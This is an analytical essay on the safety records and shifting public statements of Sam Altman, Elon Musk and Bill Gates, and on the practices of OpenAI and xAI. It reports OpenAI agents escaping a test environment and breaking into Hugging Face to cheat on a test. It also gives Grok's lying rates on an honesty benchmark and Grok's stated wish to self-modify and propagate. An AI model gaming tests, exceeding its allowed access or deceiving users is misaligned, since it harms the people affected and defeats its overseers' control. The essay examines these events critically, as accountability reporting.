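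Altman made his joke that June about the end of the world and great companies in an interview at a conference held by Airbnb, but the danger evidently worried him. According to Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, he also said there that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. Galef, writing for the Future of Life Institute, noted that $100 billion was about ten thousand times the size of the institute's own grants program.

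Altman was still giving such warnings after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft announced a new investment of several billion dollars in OpenAI. That same month, Altman told an audience of investors and founders that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us". Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT*, treated the remark as news because it came from Altman. The next month Altman wrote that a superintelligence with the wrong goals "could cause grievous harm to the world", and that an autocratic government with a decisive lead in the technology could too.

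On May 16 he told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong", a phrase that Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* later cited in criticizing him. He also asked for a new agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could withdraw a license from a company that broke its safety standards. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, told the senators that Altman's worst fear was not unemployment and that Altman had not said what it was. Altman said only after this that he feared the industry would do "significant harm to the world". He did not mention extinction, although he signed a statement about it two weeks later.

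### Licensing in Washington, lobbying in Brussels

While Altman was asking Congress for regulation, the European Union was finishing its AI Act, the first broad law on the subject. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken it. In a paper sent in September 2022, the company argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a "high-risk" system, a category with stricter requirements for documentation and human oversight. The version that the European Parliament approved did not classify general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the act's aims. Eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said it had no plans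 to leave.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Altman wanted licenses for systems much more dangerous than GPT-3. DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023) connected the testimony to the post on governing superintelligence that he, Brockman and Sutskever published the following week. The post proposed an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, and suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability could grow each year. It also proposed leaving weaker models free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The blog Jabberwocking quoted that exemption and called the proposal "pie in the sky", arguing that superintelligence was the better part of 20 years away and that OpenAI was not offering to regulate anything that existed. The three men had said it might take ten years. If they were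 right, the exemption was reasonable, but it still meant that OpenAI would face regulation later and sell its products in the meantime.

Someone who sincerely held this position should have become keener on licensing as the models improved, but Altman became less keen. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, 2025, the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked him what would happen if the United States followed Europe and required companies to get government approval in advance. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". Cruz's question was loaded, with a heavy-handed European procedure in mind, and Altman still accepted that there should be some rules. But a license is a form of advance approval, and Altman had volunteered the idea two years earlier, when the most capable model in the world was GPT-4. He did not tell the committee that he had found a better safeguard. Two months before the hearing,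 OpenAI had asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

### The promise to the Superalignment team

OpenAI made its most specific safety promise in July 2023. It announced a team called Superalignment, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company wrote that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and that nobody yet had a way to steer it. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over those four years.

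The promised computing power was less than 20% of OpenAI's total in any later year. If the company's supply grew fivefold, for example, the promised amount would be 4% of the new total. It was still a lot of hardware for safety research. But in May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had never given it to the team and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

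Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month, less than a year after the announcement, and OpenAI distributed the rest of the team among its other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied, agreeing that the company had a lot more to do and saying it was committed to doing it.

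This matters more than a change of tone because computing power was OpenAI's scarcest resource and the one it competed hardest for. Handing over a fifth of it would have been a costly signal, and therefore strong evidence of fear, but announcing the gift required almost no sacrifice. OpenAI's leaders may have been sincerely worried and still broken the promise because they were short of chips, but in that case they were not worried enough to put the research ahead of the products.

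### "The best world ever"

In an interview shortly before the board dismissed him in November 2023, Altman said he didn't think everyone would go extinct and that "we're heading towards the best world ever", as Lovely recorded in Obsolete. These remarks can be reconciled with the extinction statement, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can expect humanity to survive and still want governments to treat the risk as seriously as nuclear war. They are much harder to reconcile with what he wrote in 2015, when he did not expect a good outcome.

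At MIT in May 2024, Altman acknowledged that his estimate of the probability of doom "is not zero", Brian Eastwood reported for the university's business school. He added that society always keeps a place for doomsayers, whom he spoke of as other people, and that he was glad they existed. That September he published "The Intelligence Age", an essay in which he wrote that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). Lovely noted that the essay never mentions extinction and that the only harm it specifies is to the labor market. At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in December, Altman said "I assume we'll figure out" how to make a superintelligent model technically safe. An analysis on the website of the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ objected that this assumed a lot.

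Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves so fast that nobody can predict what follows. Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that it was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He said that people still had to solve the problem of getting AI to pursue what they really want, but he presented this as a task on the way to abundance and gave no hint that failure might kill everyone. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts, then accused him of trying to persuade readers that all would be well when "the default is for everything to be not fine", an opinion Altman himself had expressed in nearly the same words ten years earlier.

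In 2015, Altman thought superintelligence was probably decades away. In these essays he forecast it within years, yet he sounded less afraid of it.

### The attack on Altman's home

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. The authorities charged a 20-year-old man from Texas, who allegedly went on to OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Police said he was carrying an anti-AI document. Two days later someone reported gunfire near the house, though the police released the first suspects. Altman published a photograph of his husband and child, hoping it might dissuade the next attacker.

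Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then called for calmer talk about AI. He told *The San Francisco Standard* that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and that putting such thoughts out had consequences. He contrasted people who expect AI to bring universal abundance with "doomers", who he said have a dark view of humanity. He also said the industry had to explain better why AI would be good for people and their families.

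Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* answered that the executives had themselves been the doomers, at least while it suited them, and quoted Altman's 2015 joke and his 2023 "lights-out" remark. Capital Brief similarly complained that the founders of AI companies had chosen to compare their product to pandemics and nuclear war, and now seemed baffled that people believed them.

The critics are right about the history. Lehane's description of a doomer fits Altman in 2015 rather well, and a company can't reasonably call a belief irresponsible when its chief executive helped make it respectable. But Gizmodo goes too far when it offers readers only two choices, to dismiss Altman as unserious or to take him at his word and wonder what to do about it. Most people who took him at his word signed letters or lobbied legislators. An honest warning doesn't become a call to violence because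 a violent person hears it. If Altman believed what he said in 2015 and 2023, he was right to say it, and the attack was no reason for anyone else to stop giving such warnings.

### After the break-in at Hugging Face

Altman's tone began to darken again before OpenAI had reported any accident. In *Our principles* (2026), published about two weeks after the attack, he wrote that a flourishing future "is not guaranteed" and discussed who would hold power. According to The Decoder, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in June that automating everything would be "unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous", and called for an international body that could slow AI development. In the same post, they said they expected AI to be doing a significant part of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

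Then, in July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attempt to cheat on the test. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 agents had taken part. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, pointed out that the agents were still pursuing a task that people had given them, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. Both facts limit what the incident proved. Still, the agents' behavior was close to the mechanism Altman had described in 2015, in which a program reaches its target by a route its makers did not foresee.

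In his first reported comments, on a podcast released a few days after the disclosure, Altman said that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that he expected what followed to be "hugely positive, awesome for the world". He may have recorded it before the incident became public. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that he said on another podcast a month later that he worried a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI. This danger is real, and it is convenient for OpenAI to talk about because the remedy it recommends is to spread AI as widely as possible, which is also its business, whereas nobody can argue that spreading AI is a remedy for the risk of extinction.

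Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun to act more cautiously than Altman spoke in interviews. The company said in August that it had halted training for two weeks after the break-in, and in September it paused training on its most capable models for another review.

On September 9, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quoted a statement that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". By September 11, Altman had told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other laboratories. *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (The News International, 2026) noted that this came days after the resignation and weeks before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (Slashdot,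 2026), which summarized the same Bloomberg report, instead connected it with the models that had escaped human control.

Two days later Altman endorsed "pacing" AI development and accepted that it would have a downside, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He wrote on X that AI could go very badly if people lost control of it, or if one person, company or country used it to dominate everyone else. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reported that he called for a "narrow middle path" between the two. In an interview published on September 15, he described the break-in as OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. He said the company should not train or release a model without a credible case that people could monitor and control it, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading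 OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

#### The limits proposed in November

In early November, Altman repeated that people must keep control of AI, as Free Press Journal reported in *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*. On the 30th, he and Brockman made a proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, giving human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it may surpass people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explained that laboratories would agree on a series of capability levels, and none would go past a level until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough. The two founders wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing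 Too Fast*, thought Altman's concern was a story fit for the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, since as head of OpenAI he could do something about the speed of AI.

Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding, which goes further than anything Altman had published in the reassuring years. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, found little substance in the practical proposals. OpenAI wants to measure capability mainly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Pachocki concedes that the score is hard to compare between laboratories and misses what a model gains by reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI calculates its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders can't check them. The founders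 name no first limit, no date and nobody to enforce the agreement, and they don't mention government. Amodei had published detailed proposals for legislation a few hours earlier.

This is largely the May 2023 idea of a shared limit on how quickly frontier AI advances, without the inspection agency that was supposed to enforce it. In 2015, too, Altman had wanted governments to handle oversight.

### Three dismissals in October

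Between the September warnings and the November proposal, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said on October 9 that an investigation had found that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". The researchers disputed that and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, the group that investigated the break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. All three wrote that they feared the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or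 speaking out".

Both sides may be describing the same conduct. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule by telling an outside evaluator something that matters for safety, and a company that had just suffered a serious security failure had some reason to be strict. Outsiders cannot judge whether dismissal was fair without knowing what the three disclosed. The timing is still awkward for Altman, who had told *Fortune* less than a month earlier that AI companies should report and investigate serious accidents more openly. That openness depends on people like these being willing to talk to groups like METR.

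### Incentives, evidence or audience

Altman may have changed his tone because his interests changed, because he learned something about AI, or because he was talking to different people. Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

If Altman's incentives caused the change, he should have become more reassuring as warnings became more damaging to OpenAI, whatever was happening in the research. If he was responding to evidence, his tone should have changed with what AI systems did, and OpenAI's spending on safety should have changed with it. If he was adjusting to his audience, he should have said different things to different listeners at about the same time, while his own opinion stayed much the same.

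| Episode | Incentives | Evidence | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleak warnings in early 2023, after ChatGPT's success | Poor fit | Good fit | Partial fit |
| Reassurance from late 2023 | Good fit | Poor fit | Partial fit |
| Opposition to approval in advance, May 2025 | Good fit | Poor fit | Good fit |
| Call for an international brake, June 2026 | Partial fit | Partial fit | Good fit |
| Pauses in training, August and September 2026 | Poor fit | Good fit | Partial fit |

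The case that evidence changed Altman's mind is weakest in the second half of 2023. Language models had by then turned out to follow instructions fairly well, which nobody could have counted on in 2015. But Altman already knew that when he gave his "lights-out" warning, five months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. In July 2023 the company wrote that it had no way to control a superintelligence. By November he was predicting the best world ever, though no published result had solved the problem in between. Lovely allows that executives' views may really have changed, but thinks it would be a grave mistake to infer from ChatGPT's ability to follow instructions that anyone could control something far more capable.

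Over the same months, warnings became riskier for OpenAI. In 2015 and even in early 2023, talk of catastrophe committed the company to very little, because no legislature was close to acting on it. By the end of 2023 the European Union had agreed on the AI Act, and California's SB 1047 followed in 2024. OpenAI also had large customers and was raising more and more money. Lovely lists investors, lawyers and regulators among the pressures on the founders and considers the fear of regulation probably the strongest. This explains why Altman dropped licensing as well as the talk of extinction, and why the Superalignment team didn't get its chips. He need not have lied, because a man who thinks the chance of disaster is real but modest can gradually stop mentioning it and believe that he has become more balanced.

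September 2026 is the hardest month to explain by incentives, because OpenAI interrupted its most valuable work and Altman put off a share offering. The simpler account is that OpenAI's own agents broke into another company and this alarmed him. The pauses came before the public warnings, as one would expect if he was reacting to an event rather than managing his reputation. A defender of the incentives theory could reply that the incentives had changed too. The public was angry, the staff was frightened, and a company that has to slow down would like its competitors to do the same. (OpenAI's founders say openly that without shared standards the more careful company loses ground.) All of this is plausible, but a theory that explains both warning and reassurance by the same self-interest needs to predict which one will occur.

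Even so, the evidence does not explain all of the 2026 statements. The call for an international brake came before the break-in, while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to a public that had turned against AI. The strongest warnings came seven weeks after the break-in, in the week when Coxon's post had made extinction front-page news.

Changes of audience best explain the contradictions within a few days or weeks, such as when Altman asked senators to require licenses and then threatened to leave Europe over its rules. They explain the longer trend less well. The two Senate hearings are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the speaker, chamber and subject were the same. In 2023 the senators wanted to hear about danger, in 2025 Cruz, the chairman, wanted to hear about beating China, and both times Altman mostly agreed with his questioners. But by 2025 agreeing with Cruz also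 served OpenAI's interests, so comparing the hearings can't establish whether Altman's message changed because of his audience or his company's interests.

The timing of Altman's statements best fits a change in his incentives from late 2023 to 2025, and a change in the evidence from August 2026 onward. It does not fit the charge that he invented his fear to sell AI, because he played down that fear while sales were growing fastest. His interests seem to have influenced when he stopped warning more than why he began.

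## Musk's safety practice at xAI

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada on March 9, 2023, and about two weeks later signed the open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development. He explained the apparent contradiction that July, when he announced the company. In a live audio discussion on Twitter, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build it well instead.

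This is the race argument again, and signing a petition that one expects to fail is not dishonest. But a pause would not have hurt Musk, since xAI released its first model only in November 2023, and it would have held back the competitors he needed to catch. His later conduct at xAI is better evidence of his sincerity, because there he had the control that his co-founders had refused him at OpenAI.

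### Thirteen months as a benefit corporation

xAI started as an ordinary for-profit company. In April 2023 it became a benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh the public good alongside profit. It dropped that status in May 2024 without announcing the change, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly review of how AI companies handle safety. From that November, xAI nevertheless described itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation. It did so in the lawsuit in which Musk accuses OpenAI of abandoning its own public purpose, and it was still doing so in May 2025.

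The court filings may have been a lawyer's mistake, but xAI chose to give up its status as a public benefit corporation. That was an odd choice for Musk, who later testified that only people who don't seek a profit can make AI safe. The practical loss was probably small, since generally only shareholders can enforce a benefit corporation's duties, and Google DeepMind has never had the status. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic also answers to a trust whose members own no Anthropic shares, and OpenAI's operating company answers to the OpenAI Foundation. xAI has no similar oversight. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, in a deal that valued it at about $250 billion, and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, as SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) noted.

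### The safety framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other leading developers promised to disclose what their models can do and how they assess the risks, Fortune (2025) reported. The following February, xAI (2025) published a draft framework that covered only "future models not currently in development". It promised a revised version within three months but took six to publish one.

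The August 2025 version of xAI's safety policy set a numerical limit, which is unusual for such documents. xAI would release a model only if it lied in fewer than half the cases of MASK, a test that pressures a model to assert something it doesn't believe. Within about two weeks, xAI had released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied in 71.9% of cases, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* quoted the founder of the watchdog AI Lab Watch, who accused xAI of breaking its policy and "trying to do so quietly".

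The limit was a poor one to begin with. One commenter on the LessWrong post objected that lying under pressure has almost nothing to do with whether an AI would turn against its makers. But xAI had chosen the limit itself, and had set a very low bar.

Breaking such a promise has since become riskier. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to follow their own safety policies. On December 31, the day before the law took effect, xAI published a new framework that it said complied. This looks more like legal compliance than a sacrifice for safety, though complying with a safety law still has some value.

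The June 30, 2026 version of xAI (2026) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. xAI promises to release a model only if the risks are "acceptable", and to carry out a full assessment at least once a year. Much of this is sensible, but the passage on loss of control is strange given who owns the company. xAI calls exact scenarios "speculative", and gives the example of "speculation that a superintelligent AI system hypothetically might escape the control of its developers". Musk has warned about that danger since 2014, and in August he reportedly told the staff of Cursor that it was certain to happen. Company lawyers write more cautiously than founders talk, but here the cautious wording plays down the danger. A company that took its founder's fear seriously would plan for escape as the central case.

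### What the model cards report

A model card, which some companies call a system card, is a developer's published account of a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Fortune reported in July 2025 that xAI had released Grok 4, like earlier versions, without publishing any safety testing. Since then, xAI has sometimes published model cards promptly.

| Model | Public release | Date on model card |
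|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 |
| Grok 4.1 | November 17, 2025 | November 17, 2025 |
| Grok 4.20 | Before the card | April 7, 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | August 12, 2026 |

Some of xAI's safety disclosures are quite candid. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model lied in 27% of cases on MASK, a test of honesty, down from 43% for Grok 4. It acted against its user's interests in 14% of the scenarios designed to tempt it, down from 23%. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out malicious tasks such as fraud and harassment, Grok 4.20 failed 30% of the time. The worst figure for its predecessor, in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), was 14%. xAI also disclosed that when its testers asked Grok what it would do without duties or constraints, it expressed a wish to modify itself, become more intelligent and propagate itself. Such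 answers are poor evidence of what a model would do, but a founder worried about losing control of AI should want his staff to ask the question.

The stated primary purpose of the August card, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), is to detail the model's capabilities. The safety results come after some twenty pages of scores for programming, office work and engineering. Grok 4.6 did well on some of the safety tests. On xAI's own test, it went along with 6.9% of risky hacking requests, against 23 to 36% for three models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the card omits the tests of whether Grok would sabotage its user or its maker, which took up part of the April card. Under "Behaviors", xAI reports only on lying and flattery.

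xAI also measures how well its model can help build its successors, and presents the results as a selling point. It had an early version of Grok 4.6 try to speed up its own operation. In five hours the model tried 297 changes, and three of them now run in the public product, for a gain of between 1.5 and 3.1%. The gain is tiny, but software that improves itself was one of the things Altman feared in 2015, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had just criticized xAI for not testing for this ability as a danger.

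### The safety staff

xAI has said little about how many people work on safety. About two weeks after Grok 4 came out, one of its employees wrote on X that the company "urgently" needed engineers and researchers for its safety team. CNN reported in January 2026 that several members of a team already small by the industry's standards had left in the preceding weeks. The two xAI co-founders who signed the extinction statement have gone as well. Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that backs AI safety research, and Tony Wu left in February 2026. Neither publicly blamed xAI's safety practice. By mid-2026 the index's reviewers found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team", which may partly reflect how little xAI tells outsiders.

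### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most complete independent comparison. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 points, from testing for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, using a fixed standard rather than ranking the companies against each other, and decided for themselves how much each point should count. The institute averaged the grades within each of the six areas, then averaged the area scores, using the American scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

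| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | F (0.65) |

xAI came seventh of nine, ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) it had a D, with a score of 1.17, and was fourth of eight.

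The grades depend a good deal on judgment and on what companies publish. For the first time since the index began, xAI didn't return the institute's questionnaire, and some of its low marks may result from that. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all returned theirs. The evidence also predates the June framework and the newest models. But the institute seems unlikely to be hostile to Musk. He gave it $10 million and signed its pause letter, and one of the seven reviewers, Stuart Russell, was a witness for him against OpenAI. The gap between xAI and the three leaders is also too wide for a missing questionnaire to explain.

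No company did well, and the best grade for existential safety was a D+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all loosened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. xAI isn't on that list, but it had less to abandon, since the reviewers found no procedure there that tied release decisions to whether a model had breached a limit.

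Observers have also noticed a gap between what Musk says and what xAI does in politics. Musk personally supported California's SB 1047, but xAI had been largely silent on safety rules. It did sue to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law would expose trade secrets and force the company to speak. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the law as modest on its face. The lawsuit doesn't contradict Musk's warnings, since the law has little to do with extinction, but it makes him seem less welcoming of oversight of his own company.

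### Grok's antisemitic posts

On July 8, 2025, Grok's account on X spent several hours praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks, at one point calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI had just changed the standing instructions that Grok receives before each conversation. The new instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, so it copied extremists who wrote to it. xAI deleted posts and withdrew the instructions. In its apology four days later, the company said the instructions had been live for 16 hours. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content over insults to the country's president, and Poland's digital minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission.

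The July failure was the third of its kind that year. In February someone at xAI had altered Grok's instructions so that it censored some political content, and in May another unauthorized change led it to make racially charged statements. After the May incident xAI began to publish the instructions, and the index found that neither OpenAI nor Google published theirs. This openness let outsiders see part of what had gone wrong in July.

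xAI released Grok 4 the day after the Hitler posts. The programmer Simon Willison soon found that when users asked it about controversial subjects, it sometimes searched X for Musk's own opinion before answering. This is hard to reconcile with Musk's plan for safe AI, which depends on a model that seeks the truth for itself.

### The sexualized images of early 2026

The second scandal did far more damage. From late December 2025, users of X found they could reply to a photograph of a real woman and have Grok publish a version with her clothes removed or replaced by a bikini. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualized images in eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The center is not a neutral source on Musk, and an estimate from a sample can be far off, but even a tenth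 of that number would be an enormous failure.

xAI first limited image-making on X to paying subscribers, and about a week later said that it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Musk accused his critics of looking for an excuse for censorship and said he knew of no naked images of minors. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on January 12. California's attorney general opened one two days later and soon ordered xAI to stop, and the European Commission began formal proceedings before the end of the month. In February French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices as part of a wider inquiry.

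The July failure happened because xAI's staff didn't foresee what a few lines of instructions would do. In January, Grok did roughly what its users asked, and xAI had given hundreds of millions of people a powerful image editor without adequate limits. Other companies had already shown that a developer can refuse most such requests. The January failure is better evidence of what Musk was willing to give up for safety, because the remedy was known and mainly required making the product less permissive.

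### Renting computers to Anthropic

Willison noted that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to use "all of the capacity" of xAI's Colossus data center. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) put the price at $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, which makes Anthropic SpaceX's biggest customer. The November 11 report also described Musk mocking Anthropic because it might create the superintelligence it fears.

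The joke fairly summarizes the case against Anthropic. The same case applies to Musk, who has feared superintelligence for longer and is also trying to build it. He now rents computers to Anthropic, which may use them to build superintelligence first.

The race argument could justify the deal, since the index suggests that Anthropic is the most careful of the leading companies. But if Musk thought this way, he would have little reason to keep competing with Anthropic or to ridicule its fears. The deal does not prove that his own fear is insincere. Anthropic would probably have found the computers elsewhere, if later or at a higher price, so refusing might have achieved little. Still, he accepted $15 billion a year when refusing it would have been strong evidence that his fear was sincere.

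### What can be said for Musk

The argument that xAI had to catch up before its caution could matter has some force for 2023 and 2024, when the company was small and its models were well behind, but much less now. Musk's defenders can argue that a company with a weak model influences nobody and can't do safety research on abilities its models lack. But in July 2026 Musk described Grok 4.5 as in the same class as Anthropic's Opus models, Axios reported, and a month later his company said that Grok 4.6 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in some areas. Catching up also can't explain why xAI didn't publish safety tests on the day of release, answer a questionnaire or keep a legal status, because these steps would hardly have slowed it down.

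A deeper problem with the defense is that a newcomer that cuts corners to catch up may lose the safety advantage that was supposed to justify its entry. If the newcomer in the earlier example carried a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 10%, the total risk would be 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 20% = 22%, compared with 20% if it stayed out. Its entry would then increase the risk even if nobody else hurried. xAI could still become careful once it leads, but Musk has made no binding promise to do that.

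xAI failed both at keeping its chatbot from being rude or obscene and at guarding against AI that might kill everyone, which the index treats as separate problems. A better defense of Musk is that someone could reasonably spend little effort on the first problem and a great deal on the second, but there is little sign that xAI put much effort into the second. A bikini picture doesn't show that xAI can't control a superintelligence. The July posts do have some modest bearing on that larger danger, because a company that can't predict what a short instruction will do to a chatbot, and learns the result from the public, has habits nobody would want around a much stronger system.

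Musk's competitors have also failed on safety, some of them badly. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was closer to the disaster Musk predicts than anything Grok is known to have done. These failures are good evidence against the view that xAI is uniquely dangerous, but they only weakly answer the charge that Musk is inconsistent, because he founded xAI on the claim that the others were careless and he would do better. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks after its accident, while xAI has not publicly reported a similar pause. Musk's clearest sacrifice for safety while running xAI remains his support for SB 1047.

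## Gates and other warners who finance AI companies without running them

Bill Gates, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have each had a financial interest in AI companies while warning of AI's dangers or paying for work to reduce them. None of them runs an AI laboratory, so they can't be warning people in order to stay in charge of one, though they may still have money to gain. Musk and Altman decide how their companies test and release AI models, so those companies' records are evidence of how seriously the two men take the danger. Investors don't make these decisions, so it is less clear whether the worries of Gates, Tallinn and Moskovitz have any effect on the companies they help to finance.

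### Gates's milder warnings

Gates agreed with Musk only in part. In January 2015, he said that he was concerned about superintelligence and that he agreed with Musk, according to Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015). But Gates expected the first few decades of capable machines to be good for people if they managed the change well.

Gates signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and six weeks later he published a much calmer essay, *The risks of AI are real but manageable*. In it he asked what would happen if a future AI decided it no longer needed humans, and called this a fair question. But extinction was not among the five main risks TIME found in the essay, which were misinformation, cyberattacks, lost jobs, biased or invented answers, and harm to students' learning. Kelly, in *Bill Gates says AI risks are real but nothing we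 can’t handle*, thought Gates sounded less worried than some other Silicon Valley executives.

Gates was confident mainly because people had controlled dangerous inventions before, as when they adopted seat belts after they started driving cars. This argument depends on a society surviving its early mistakes and learning from them, so it is a good argument about deepfakes and lost jobs but a poor one about extinction.

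In his annual letter of January 2026, Gates again stressed the misuse of AI and its effect on jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that he considered a non-government group using freely available AI to design a biological weapon a greater risk than a natural pandemic.

### Gates, Microsoft and OpenAI

Gates's best-documented interest in AI is through Microsoft, and accounts of his part in its dealings with OpenAI differ. Satya Nadella recalled that when Microsoft was preparing to invest its first billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, Gates told him, "you're going to burn this billion dollars" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*). But according to Quartz, Microsoft executives told Business Insider in 2024 that Gates had brokered the partnership after courting OpenAI and Altman since 2016. Both accounts may be true, since Gates could have brokered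 the partnership and still doubted that Microsoft would get its money back.

Neither account gives safety as a reason for the deal. Fortune (2024) reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, warned Nadella and Gates in a 2019 email that the company was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Scott was worried that Google was ahead, whereas OpenAI's founders had worried that it would be careless.

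The executives also said that Gates, four years after leaving the board, still advised Nadella on AI strategy and reviewed products. One said that the leadership sought his opinion on every major change. If so, Gates had considerable influence without a title, and the description "an investor who doesn't manage" fits him only loosely. By October 2025 Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion.

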